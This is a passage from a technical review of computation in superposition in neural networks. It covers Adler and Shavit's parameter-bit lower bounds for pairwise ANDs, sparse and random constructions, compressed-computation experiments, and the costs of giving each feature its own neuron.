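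How accurate a network appears to be on pairwise ANDs depends on the test inputs. A million input features form about 500 billion pairs. If a network has to compute the ANDs of only a million pairs, it can always output 0 and be wrong on just one in 500,000 of the inputs with two active features. Adler and Shavit avoid this by measuring errors only on the m inputs that should activate an output, where such a network is always wrong. As Shi and colleagues point out, the bound therefore doesn't cover a network that is accurate only on average over all pairs.

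### From parameter bits to neurons

A weight matrix between two layers of n neurons has n² entries. With L such matrices and b bits per weight, the network has about Lbn² parameter bits, so

n ≥ √(log₂(m!)/(Lb)).

If the number of weight matrices L and the number of bits per weight b are constant, a network that computes m features needs n = Ω(√(m log m)) neurons per layer. For a million features, one matrix and 8 bits per weight, the network needs 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights. That requires a layer of about 1,520 neurons, compared with a million if each feature had its own neuron. The table gives the requirement for different error rates.

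| Share of test inputs the network may get wrong | Parameter bits | Neurons, one 8-bit matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.5 million | 1,520 |
| 10% | 14.5 million | 1,348 |
| 25% | 8.7 million | 1,045 |
| 45% | 1.5 million | 435 |

The required number of parameter bits is a more basic result than the required number of neurons. It does not depend on whether the inputs or outputs are in superposition, so superposition can reduce the number of neurons needed but not the number of parameter bits. The number of neurons also depends on how the bits are arranged. At 16 bits per weight, the requirement for error-free computation falls to 1,075 neurons. A network with a hundred 8-bit matrices would have enough parameter bits with only 152 neurons per layer, although each layer would still have to be wide enough to carry the features.

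Solving for m instead gives the largest number of features an architecture can compute, which is O(n²/log n) for constant depth and precision. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first subexponential bound on capacity. With 1,000 neurons and one 8-bit matrix, the limit is about 460,000 features. Doubling the neurons to 2,000 raises it to about 1.7 million, a little less than four times as many.

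Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute any list of pairwise ANDs with O(√m log m) neurons, so their lower bound is nearly the best possible for this problem.

### Why storing takes so much less

A layer of 10,000 neurons has room for 72 billion nearly perpendicular directions. They overlap so little that a threshold of ½ reads every on-off feature correctly when at most two features are active. By the counting bound, a single matrix of 8-bit weights between two layers of this width can compute at most about 34 million features in an arbitrary order. Doubling the number of neurons squares the number of directions but multiplies the limit on computed features by less than four.

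A neural network's activations only have to identify the few features that are active on the current input, but its weights have to specify how to compute every feature, because any of them could be needed on the next input. Similarly, a seven-digit number is enough to pick out any of ten million telephone subscribers, but an exchange that lets every subscriber forward calls to any other needs a table with ten million entries.

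The comparison also leaves out the information needed to describe the feature directions. The storage results count only neurons, because a layer does not contain a list of the directions it uses. A computed feature can be read directly from the layer that stores its inputs. For an AND, a neuron does this by adding the readings of the two features and applying a threshold. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers such readings when the layer's width n is much larger than k log k, where k is the number of active features. It reports that the number of features the layer can hold is then exponential in n/k, and that reading ANDs reliably takes no more capacity than recovering the features themselves. This depends on choosing the right threshold, since setting it midway between the values for a true and a false AND reduces the number of features from m to m^(1/4).

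This is consistent with Adler and Shavit. Each AND needs its own reading neuron with n weights, so reading m of them takes mn weights. Since n must grow at least in proportion to log m, the total is at least on the order of m log m, as the counting bound requires. The m results also occupy m neurons, while the bound on neurons applies when the network must fit all the new features back into a layer of width n.

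### Parameters as an estimate of features

Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes, because m features require Ω(m log m) parameter bits and their construction uses O(m log² m) parameters. In the example with a million features, the minimum is 18.5 bits per feature, or a little more than two 8-bit weights.

This is an upper limit for a given network, and the actual number may be much lower. A network with random weights, or with all its weights set to 0, has as many parameters as a trained one. The estimate is good only if the network uses its parameters efficiently, and neither theorem shows that training achieves this.

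Adler and Shavit also derive a limit on compression. Engineers often shrink a network by pruning, which removes weights, or by distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the original. If the smaller network must be able to compute every function that the original architecture could, it needs at least as many parameter bits as the bound requires. But people who compress a model usually want to preserve only what that model does. Shi and colleagues note that the limit applies to either method only if the model's task satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

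### One network computes one function

The most important of these assumptions is that the architecture must be able to compute every function in a large family. A trained network computes only one function, which may have a short description. Counting functions gives no lower bound for any particular function, because T could have that function built in.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute the AND of every pair of input features. The number of inputs determines the set of pairs, so the network needs no parameters to specify which pairs to combine. They cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues that, when there are enough features, performs this task with fewer neurons than the bound requires for the same number of ANDs in an arbitrary order.

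Adler and Shavit answer that the bound describes what an architecture can express before training. Engineers choose an architecture before they know what it will learn from the data, so it needs enough parameters for any function it might have to learn. This argument is convincing for arbitrary facts, such as the capitals of countries, because no formula gives them and a network that can learn any such table from data needs enough bits to hold it. The argument is less convincing for features that follow a rule. A network can recognize that a number is even from its last digit, and this rule takes no more parameters for a million numbers than for a hundred.

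### Outputs in any order

The proof for pairwise ANDs fixes the pairs, and all the information lies in the order of the outputs. This order is arguably artificial, because features in a trained network have no inherent numbering. Adler and Shavit therefore also give bounds for a version in which only the set of ANDs matters.

A set of q input features has N = q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and there are at least (N/m)ᵐ ways to choose m of them. The network therefore needs at least m log₂(N/m) bits. This is Ω(m log q) if m is smaller than N by a factor of some power of q, but only Ω(m) if m is a fixed fraction of N. When the network can make errors, Adler and Shavit prove Ω(m) for m up to half of N and error rates below one in eight.

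This weakens the result more when there are fewer pairs to choose from. With a million input features and a million ANDs, N/m is about 500,000 and the bound is 18.9 million bits, about the same as before. With 2,000 input features there are 1,999,000 pairs, and choosing a million of them takes about 2.0 million bits. One 8-bit matrix then needs about 500 neurons instead of 1,520. If the network has to compute all the pairs, there is only one possible set and the bound falls to zero.

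However, the order is sometimes a real requirement. The next layer's weights are set to read "French contract law" from a particular position. If both layers are trained together, any arrangement can work, and the unordered bound seems more appropriate. The order is part of the task when the arrangement is fixed from outside, as it is for the list of tokens a language model can output.

### On-off features and language models

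The tasks are Boolean, so every feature is either on or off, and the test inputs for pairwise ANDs have only two active features. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that Boolean tasks don't capture the continuous values in modern models. The lower bound on bits still applies to an architecture that can compute any list of ANDs for features of varying strength, because it can also compute them for features that are fully on or off. It remains unclear whether language models have to solve tasks this arbitrary.

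For language models, Adler and Shavit sketch an argument but leave the proof to future work. They imagine training one architecture on a text of r words, then again on the same words in different random orders. If every two sufficiently different orders produced functions that disagree on enough inputs, the architecture would need Ω(r log r) parameter bits.

That premise may be false. Two random shuffles of a text share their word frequencies but almost no other regularities, so a model that learns general patterns would learn nearly the same function from either. Only a model that memorizes the text would reliably distinguish them, and memory is limited. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights has at most 2^(8 trillion) possible settings of those weights. A text of ten trillion words has far more orders than that, so many of them must lead to exactly the same weights. The sketch also overcounts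 the orders, because texts repeat words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are at most 100,000ʳ texts of r words, or about 17 bits per word at any length.

### Why faster computers do not help

Adler and Shavit present their proof as a way of sending messages. Alice wants to send Bob a number between 1 and m!. They have agreed beforehand on the procedure T and on a numbering of all the tables. Alice looks up the table with her number and sends Bob its parameter string. Bob runs T with that string on every input, writes down the resulting table and finds its number. If T makes errors, they use only the tables on the error-correcting list, and Bob picks the table closest to the one he wrote down. If the parameter strings could be much shorter than the bound for most tables, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

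Alice and Bob can take as long as they like over each step, so the bound holds even if P = NP, and a better training algorithm cannot get around it. The bound also does not determine how long it takes to find suitable parameters when there are enough bits to hold them.

### Without sparsity

Adler and Shavit report one link between this problem and computational hardness, which they credit to Ryan Williams. If a single layer with o(m/log m) neurons (growing more slowly than m/log m) could compute m pairwise ANDs correctly however many input features are active, that would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture.

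The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide whether a collection of N lists of 0s and 1s, each of length d, contains two lists that have no 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes time proportional to N²d. *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2024) describes faster algorithms for d = c log N, but their advantage shrinks as c grows. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a c for which no algorithm solves the problem in time N^(2−ε) when d = c log N.

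A theorem in Williams's paper shows how a small layer would lead to a fast algorithm. Here is one way to make the connection for ReLU neurons whose weighted sums give the ANDs exactly.

1. Split 2m input features into two lists, x and y, and let the layer compute the AND of xᵢ and yᵢ for each position i. The lists are orthogonal exactly when all m ANDs are 0, and therefore when their sum is 0. Each AND is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so the total is one too.
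2. Each neuron is on if the part of its input that comes from x exceeds a number that depends only on y. Once we know which neurons are on, the total is an ordinary weighted sum of x and y. It is 0 exactly when one number computed from x equals another computed from y.
3. Equality tests can also replace the comparisons in step 2. When two binary numbers differ, the larger one has a 1 and the smaller one a 0 at the first digit where they differ, and all earlier digits are equal. There are 2ᵐ possible lists on each side, so m + 1 binary digits are enough to rank all the numbers that one neuron compares. This gives at most 2m + 3 cases per neuron, and at most (2m + 3)ⁿ cases for n neurons. Each case is a single test of whether a label for x equals a label for y.
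4. If n is o(m/log m), the number of cases grows more slowly than any exponential function of m. Williams proves that the Orthogonal Vectors problem then has an algorithm that takes time N^(1+ε), for every ε > 0 and every c. The reason equality tests help is that one can sort the labels and look for matches, without comparing every pair.

The conjecture matters here only because the neurons can have unlimited precision. If each activation has O(log m) bits, a counting argument is enough. With no limit on the number of active features, the m ANDs in step 1 can be on or off in any of 2ᵐ combinations, so the layer must carry at least m bits. This takes Ω(m/log m) neurons whether or not the conjecture is true. When few features are active at once, far fewer combinations occur, which allows the constructions with about √m neurons.

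The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture is also less secure than it was. Its main support was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns formulas that combine many conditions on n on-off variables, each involving at most k of them. SETH implies that for large k, no algorithm for deciding whether all the conditions can hold at once is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) refers to the refutation of two standard hypotheses of this kind. One concerned the 3SUM problem, and the other was apparently SETH, since the follow-up work includes studies of new algorithms for such formulas. SETH implies the conjecture but not the reverse, so the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false.

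Williams himself considered that the conjecture might be false. He used computer searches to break the orthogonality problem into equality tests for lists of up to six positions, and never needed more tests than positions. If the number of tests continued to grow this slowly, the conjecture would be false. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (Choudhury, Limaye and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of the conjecture for restricted kinds of computation. For example, any circuit built only from AND and OR gates needs nearly N² gates to decide that no orthogonal pair exists. This does not prove the conjecture itself, because a general algorithm can do much more than such a circuit.

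## Constructions that come close to the bounds, and whether training finds them

Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes m pairwise ANDs with O(√m log m) neurons per layer, close to the lower bound of Ω(√(m log m)). Instead of training the network, they choose its connections at random, following a recipe that depends on the list of ANDs. They then test it on every pair of active inputs and start again if it fails. The recipe shows how neurons can share the computation and gives researchers a pattern to look for in trained networks.

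### Sending both inputs to the same neurons

Suppose there are a million ANDs, each with two input features of its own, such as "French" and "contract law". At most two inputs are active at once, and each layer has 80,000 neurons.

1. Compress the inputs. Each input feature gets a random set of about 20 neurons. When the feature is active, it adds 1 to every neuron in its set.
2. Decompress them. The reading of a feature is the average activation of its 20 neurons. This is at least 1 if the feature is active and usually 0 if it is not, because two random sets rarely share a neuron.
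3. Route the readings. Each AND gets a random set of about 20 neurons in the next layer, called its output channel. Both of its inputs send their readings to every neuron in the channel.
4. Subtract 1 and apply the ReLU. The sum in the channel is 2, 1 or 0, depending on how many of the two inputs are active. Subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 or −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The channel is now on only if both inputs are active.
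5. Compress the results. The average over each channel is the value of the AND, which goes to a fresh random set of neurons. A threshold then removes the remaining noise.

Averaging and routing are both weighted sums, so one can multiply their weights together in advance. Decompression then doesn't need room for two million readings. The network contains only the resulting 80,000-by-80,000 table and never computes the reading of "French" as a separate number.

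Two more ReLU steps apply the threshold, turning every value up to ¼ into exactly 0 and every value from ¾ to 1 into exactly 1. The next round of ANDs therefore starts without errors, so any number of rounds can follow.

### Where the square root comes from

Some inactive features have nonzero readings, and these errors determine how wide the layer must be. Two active features turn on about 40 neurons. About one in a hundred inactive features has one of these neurons in its set, which gives it a reading of 1/20 instead of 0. Each neuron in the next layer belongs to about 250 channels, so it receives 500 readings. About five of them are wrong, and together they add 0.25 to the neuron's input.

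With r neurons per feature, the same calculation gives an average error of 4mr²/n². To keep this error constant, n must grow in proportion to r√m. But r must also grow, roughly as log m, because otherwise some of the random sets would be empty or nearly empty. This gives n = O(√m log m).

In the example, 80,000 neurons compute what would take a million with one neuron per AND. The 80,000 is still about 50 times the lower bound of 1,520 neurons for a single 8-bit matrix, although the two formulas differ by a factor of only √log m, or about 4.5. The noise figure of 0.25 is an average, and some neurons receive several times as much, so a network that is right on every input has to be even wider.

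### Features that feed many ANDs

A feature such as "French" could be an input to thousands of ANDs. Adler and Shavit define an input's feature influence as the number of output features it can affect. An input with high influence is a problem because it sends its reading to the channels of every AND that uses it.

If two active inputs each feed 32 ANDs, each input reaches about 640 neurons, and the two share about five of these by chance. Those five turn on even if the inputs have no AND in common. After averaging and recompression, they add an error of only about 0.02 to a neuron in the final layer. If each input feeds 320 ANDs, the two share nearly 500 neurons, and the final error is about 1.5, which is more than the value of a true AND. The method therefore works up to about m^(1/4) ANDs per input, which is 32 for a million ANDs.

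Each heavy input, meaning one above this limit, instead gets one random set of about 2,500 neurons, regardless of which ANDs it feeds. Any two of these sets share about 80 neurons, and the network reads the AND of the two inputs from those. This works because there are relatively few heavy inputs. A million ANDs take two inputs each, so at most about 63,000 inputs can feed more than 32 ANDs each.

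An AND of a heavy and a light input combines the two methods. Inputs that feed more than √m ANDs also need a safeguard, because two of them active together would turn on enough neurons to produce false ANDs. An extra neuron detects when two are active and switches off that part of the network, while another part computes their AND.

### More than two active features

If a third feature is active, the safeguard fails because it also switches off true ANDs. For larger k, Adler and Shavit build many copies of the network and put each input into a random half of them. With enough copies, any two active inputs appear together in some copy that contains none of the other active inputs, and that copy computes their AND.

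Each additional active feature halves the chance that a given copy isolates the right pair, so the number of copies grows exponentially with k, as O(k2ᵏ log m). For a million ANDs, this expression is about 480 when k = 3 and about 420 million when k = 20, while sharing neurons saved only a factor of 12. The construction therefore comes close to the lower bound only when very few features are active. No theorem shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable.

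### Every pair at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a fixed task they call Universal AND, which is to compute the AND of every pair of q input features. The lower bound for arbitrary lists does not cover this task.

Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it turns on when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read "French and contract law", one averages the outputs of the neurons that receive both inputs. If "French" and "chess" are active but "contract law" is not, the neurons that receive all three still turn on, and the reading is slightly above 0 when it should be 0. If each neuron receives any given input with probability p, these neurons make up a fraction p of those averaged. A small p keeps this error small, but p must be large enough for every pair of inputs to have neurons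 in common. The proof uses p = log² q/√n, which gives each pair about log⁴ q common neurons.

The table compares the widths. The notation Õ omits constants and powers of the logarithm. The third column evaluates each formula at one million, using binary logarithms and ignoring the factors the notation omits.

| Task | Neurons n | For a million | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| m ANDs in any order, 2 active inputs (Adler and Shavit) | O(√m log m) | 20,000 | exact on every input |
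| All pairs of q inputs, each input separate (Hänni and colleagues) | O(log⁸ q/ε²) | 25 billion/ε² | within ε on every input, fixed k |
| All pairs of q inputs, inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | Õ(√q/ε²) | 1,000/ε² | within ε on every input, fixed k |
| Many layers of m features each (Hänni and colleagues) | Õ(m^(2/3)k²) | 10,000k² | within ε on nearly all inputs |

Shi and colleagues warn that log⁸ q is large in practice even though logarithms grow slowly. For a million features, it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, which is still fewer neurons than the 500 billion needed for one per pair. For ten thousand features, however, the formula gives 970 million neurons, while one per pair takes 50 million. A real network may need far fewer neurons than the construction in the proof uses, but the theorem does not guarantee an improvement over one neuron per pair at that size.

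Putting the inputs in superposition makes the task harder, so the figure of 1,000 is smaller only because Õ omits logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives a larger width for this case, Õ(q^(2/3)), than the theorem's Õ(√q/ε²).

### Correcting errors between layers

A Universal-AND layer leaves a small error in each result. If later layers compute with those results, the errors can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with a correction layer, which outputs the same on-off features with less interference, essentially by rounding each one towards 0 or 1. With two layers per stage, a network with Õ(m^(2/3)k²) neurons per layer can then carry out a calculation that has m features at each stage.

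The rounding requires readings close to 0 or 1. Hänni and colleagues prove that a threshold separating "on" from "off" is not enough, because the gap between the two can be arbitrarily small. In some cases a threshold can detect each of two features, but no single layer can make their AND detectable with a threshold.

The width grows only with the square of k, much more slowly than in Adler and Shavit's construction. But m^(2/3)k² is smaller than m only if k is below m^(1/6), which is 10 for a million features. The omitted logarithms lower this limit further. Shi and colleagues also note that the published argument for deep networks is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

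### Random weights already compute ANDs

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with normally distributed random weights can do approximately the same job as the designed layer. The idea is easier to see if every weight is instead +1 or −1 at random. For any two features, the neurons then fall into two groups: those whose weights for the two features have the same sign, and those whose weights have different signs. If no other feature is active, the average activations after the ReLU are as follows.

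| Active features | Neurons with same signs | Neurons with different signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both features are active, half of the same-sign neurons receive 2 and the other half receive −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. The two inputs cancel in the neurons with different signs. The difference between the two averages is therefore the AND. Other active features add noise, which shrinks as the layer gets wider.

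A network has usable ANDs before training begins, so it is plausible that trained networks compute in superposition. Experiments are needed to determine whether training keeps and improves these ANDs.

### What small networks learn

In an early experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), separate circuits would use two neurons per feature. The network had fewer neurons than features, and with sparse inputs it learned to use the same neurons for more than one feature. Shi and colleagues describe one pattern it used, in which a feature raised a different feature's output, another neuron pushed that output below 0, and the final ReLU set it to 0.

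Some evidence also suggests that training finds output channels. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs and, as Shi and colleagues report, identified the routing pattern from the signs of the learned weights. Adler and Shavit conclude that gradient descent finds the technique by itself. However, the networks were small and were trained on the kind of task the technique was designed for.

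Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on Universal AND and got a different result. His standard setting had 100 on-off inputs, exactly three of them active, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, so only the neurons had to be shared. The loss gave equal weight to three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two active inputs, because the many pairs with no active input would otherwise have dominated it.

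In the trained networks, each neuron used only two weight values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore responded to every input and contributed to every AND. The readout again compared neurons whose weights for the two features had the same sign with those whose weights had different signs. Newgas found this dense arrangement even when there were enough neurons for each AND to have its own. With ten or more active inputs, poorer solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4, started to replace this arrangement.

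He attributes the preference for dense weights to averaging. A dense neuron picks up more noise than a sparse one, but the readout can average over many more of them. In his approximate calculation, the variance of a reading is proportional to k²/n for the dense network and k/(√n log² q) for the sparse construction, so dense weights give lower variance when k grows more slowly than √n/log² q. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours spreading the computation over many neurons.

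The experiment doesn't show that training would avoid the sparse construction in a much larger network. With q = 100 and n = 1,000, the construction's connection probability log² q/√n is 0.67 with natural logarithms and more than 1 with binary ones, so the construction isn't sparse at this size. Newgas found a similar readout when he froze the first layer at random values, and the learned two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. Much of the network's ability may therefore have come from random weights and a trained readout.

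### The dispute over compressed computation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "compressed computation", which appears in Newgas's title, for computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. Computing in superposition usually also means that the features share dimensions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes 50 of these functions perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. Theirs had a lower loss, which suggested that it was computing more than 50.

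Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network also had a residual connection, which carries the input past the neurons and adds it to the output. The inputs went through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs of others. Mathematically, this is the same as training the 50 neurons on the target

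yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where M describes the leakage. The neurons could lower the loss by fitting this extra linear term instead of computing more ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to 0, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with the leakage also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. With random leakage, the loss fell as the typical size of M's entries rose to about 0.03, and increased beyond that. The learned weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M favours. However, the curves come from single runs, as Shi and colleagues point out, and a network built by hand from M alone did not reach the trained network's loss. Exactly how the leakage helps remains unknown.

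Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers. Suppose two features compete for one neuron. The network can compute one perfectly and ignore the other, with an error of 1 on the ignored feature, or share the neuron, with an error of 0.75 on each. Ignoring one feature gives a lower sum of squared errors (1 versus 1.125), but sharing gives a lower sum of fourth powers (0.63 versus 1).

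Accordingly, the network trained with squared error learned half the features and ignored the rest, while the one trained with the fourth power learned all 100 about equally well. Powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. These comparisons of individual features count only inputs on which the feature is positive, so they leave out the interference that active features cause in inactive outputs. The fourth-power loss includes this interference, and by that measure the network that ignores half the features does 28 times worse.

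The weights resemble the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature has large positive weights to 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron receives such weights from 10 to 12 features. To test whether a feature's set of neurons identifies it, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. They did this for every pair of features with equally many neurons, and the strongest output was always that of the feature whose neurons received the activations.

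They also replaced all the weights with a rule with three adjustable numbers: one weight inside a feature's set, one outside it, and a scale for the readout. This raised the loss by only 13 per cent. Sets they designed themselves, with little overlap, worked equally well.

This is good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, although the functions it learns are only approximate. Shi and colleagues report that the outputs rise with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because smaller outputs also mean less interference. The result also depends on the loss, and language models are not normally trained on either of these two losses, so the experiment does not show which solution they would learn.

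### What would count as evidence in a language model

Even if a probe can read "French contract law" from a language model, the model may never use that AND, since even a random layer makes ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers can read the exclusive or ("one but not both") of arbitrary pairs of concepts from language models. They also caution that some features that sparse autoencoders find may play no part in the model's computation.

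A convincing case would need evidence about both the weights and the model's behaviour. Researchers would have to identify more nonlinear functions in a layer than it has neurons, and show from the weights how shared neurons produce them. They could then change the activations to switch off one AND or replace it with another, and check whether the later layers respond as predicted. Comparing the layer with a random one of the same width would also help, since training should have made the ANDs that the model uses more accurate than they would be in the random layer. Given the dispute over compressed computation, researchers would also have to rule out a linear side effect as the explanation for the model's success.

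If a layer corrects errors by rounding its features, small changes in the activations should have almost no effect on the output until they are large enough to flip a feature. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Heimersheim and Mendel that found such plateaus in the language model GPT-2 small. They regard this as weak evidence of error correction, since a plateau shows that the model tolerates small changes but not what the features are or what mechanism produces the tolerance.

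## What it costs to give each feature its own neuron

If every neuron represented one feature, researchers could interpret a network by labelling its neurons. They could try to build networks this way, but it is unclear whether such networks could be as capable as ordinary ones. The usual argument that they could not is that most features are absent from most inputs, so a neuron that represents only one feature is inactive, and therefore wasted, nearly all the time.

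### Idle neurons

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate how much capacity this wastes. They assume that each feature is 0 with probability S, independently of the others, and otherwise has a strength that takes H bits to write down. An ideal code needs H_b(S) bits per feature, on average, to record whether the feature is active, where

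H_b(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)

is the binary entropy. It needs another (1 − S)H bits for the strength, because only active features have one. If each neuron can also hold H bits, the number of neurons per feature is

R = 1 − S + H_b(S)/H.

The table applies this to 1,000 features with H = 16.

| Chance that a feature is absent (S) | Bits for which features are active | Bits for their strengths | Neurons in an ideal code |
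|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 469 | 1,600 | 129 |
| 99% | 81 | 160 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 16 | 2 |

When S is 0.99, R is about 0.015. A layer with one neuron for each of the 1,000 features could hold 16,000 bits, but it carries only 241. Marshall and Kirchner compared the formula with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues and found that it predicts the number of dimensions per feature well at each level of sparsity, except in ranges where the models kept a robust but less compact layout.

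If some features tend to occur together, an ideal code needs even fewer bits. But the formula allows any decoder, and linear decoding is more demanding. For 1,000 features with 10 active, a tolerance of ½ and a failure chance of 1 per cent, Vompa's guarantee for typical inputs takes about 980 neurons, almost one per feature. For a million features with 10 active, the same guarantee takes about 1,530. So a network that reads its features linearly can use far fewer neurons by sharing them, but only if it has many features and each is very rare.

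### Noise and redundancy

Marshall and Kirchner also explain why a network might not use the most compact code. Such a code has no redundancy, so the network cannot restore information that noise destroys. Their example is dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction D of a layer's neurons to 0 at each step. If a layer can carry C bits without dropout, a code without redundancy retains only about C(1 − D)ᴺ bits after N layers with dropout, while an error-correcting code can carry about C(1 − D) bits through all N layers. If each of ten layers drops a fifth of its neurons, the error-correcting code can retain about 80 per cent of the original capacity, and the code without redundancy about 11 per cent.

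The code in the dropout proof never uses 0 as a value, so a 0 always marks a neuron that dropout has switched off. In a sparse monosemantic layer, nearly all neurons are at 0 anyway, and an absent feature looks the same as a dropped one. The proof therefore doesn't favour one neuron per feature. Giving each feature three neurons would protect it, since all three would drop out together less than 1 per cent of the time, but the layer would have to be three times as wide. If width is limited, dropout favours spreading each feature over several neurons that it shares with others.

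A redundant code may still be easier to read as a whole. When Marshall and Kirchner trained image networks with more dropout, fewer directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and random weighted sums of neurons explained more of the variation in the input. They also had a language model describe what activates single neurons and random weighted sums in GPT-2 XL. Its descriptions of the sums were most accurate in the layers where its descriptions of single neurons were least accurate. They leave open whether redundancy helps interpretation, and they argue from cryptography that an optimal code can be infeasible to decode.

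### Counting connections instead of neurons

The argument from waste concerns activations, but a network also has to store its weights. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on parameter bits holds with or without superposition, so we can calculate how close a monosemantic network comes to it. The calculation below is new and has not been published.

1. Give each of m pairwise ANDs its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x + y − 1) for its two inputs x and y. It has two nonzero weights, both equal to 1, so the network has 2m.
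2. Describe the network by listing, for each neuron, the two inputs it reads. With q input features, one address takes log₂ q bits, and the list takes 2m log₂ q bits.
3. If every input appears in at least one AND, q is at most 2m. The list is then O(m log m) bits long, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

For a million ANDs of a million inputs, the list takes 39.9 million bits. The earlier figure of 18.5 million bits counted only the orders of a fixed set of pairs. If the choice of pairs is also free, the same counting argument gives a minimum of 38.9 million bits, so the monosemantic network is within 3 per cent of the minimum. The list uses one extra bit per AND to record the order of the two inputs, even though "French and contract law" and "contract law and French" are the same AND.

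*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) uses a similar count for trained networks. Specifying which L of a network's N parameters are nonzero takes on the order of L log N bits.

The next table compares ways of computing the million ANDs. Each weight in a dense matrix, which stores every entry including the zeros, takes 8 bits. The third row uses the width from the earlier example of Adler and Shavit's construction.

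| Network | Neurons | Stored weights | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per AND, dense matrix | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 terabyte |
| One neuron per AND, list of connections | 1,000,000 | 2 million | 5 megabytes |
| Shared neurons, random construction | 80,000 | 6.4 billion | 6.4 gigabytes |
| Minimum for any single dense matrix | 2,204 | 4.9 million | 4.9 megabytes |

Superposition reduces the number of neurons here, but hardly changes the description length. Unlike the network with shared neurons, the monosemantic network also gives the right answers however many inputs are active.

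The derivation depends on each new feature using few old ones. If a feature uses c inputs instead of two, its neuron needs c addresses. By the counting argument, a network that can compute any such feature also needs more bits, so the comparison does not change much until c is a sizeable fraction of all inputs. The derivation also assumes that someone already knows the features and their connections. A short description exists, but training may need a lot of computation to find it.

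### Why width is expensive

In the first row of the table, nearly all of the trillion weights are 0. A computer that skipped them would do two million multiplications, but the chips that run neural networks are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit into such blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, the units of Nvidia's H100 chip that multiply dense blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. They found that the slower units are still the better choice when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, because they can skip the zeros.

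A chip made for sparse networks would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never do as many operations as a dense chip of the same area. A sparse design needs wiring that can take any weight to any place, whereas a dense one passes numbers between neighbouring units.

It is harder to take advantage of sparsity during training than when running the finished network. Before training, nobody knows which two million of the trillion possible connections the network needs. Gao and colleagues start with a dense network and remove weights gradually, usually over the first half of training. Even when most weights are 0, the usual method computes a gradient for every possible weight, because any of them might need to become nonzero at the next step. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, also keeps running averages for all of them. So a monosemantic network that takes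 up little memory when finished can still need enormous matrices during training.

### What a layer loses at a fixed width

If the width cannot grow, a monosemantic layer has to leave features out. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how this affects a toy model's loss, the measure of its errors. With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and its loss depends on how common the omitted features are. With strong superposition, it represents all the features with overlapping directions. In a layer of width n, the squared overlap of two directions is typically about 1/n, so the loss is inversely proportional to the width.

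Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, and leaving a feature out adds its frequency to the loss. Doubling the width of a monosemantic layer then reduces the loss by 29 per cent, while doubling it under strong superposition halves the loss. If frequencies fall off as 1/i³, doubling the width reduces the monosemantic layer's loss by three quarters, which is more than the reduction under strong superposition. Superposition is therefore most useful when rare features together matter a great deal, which seems plausible for language because many names, facts and phrases each come up only occasionally.

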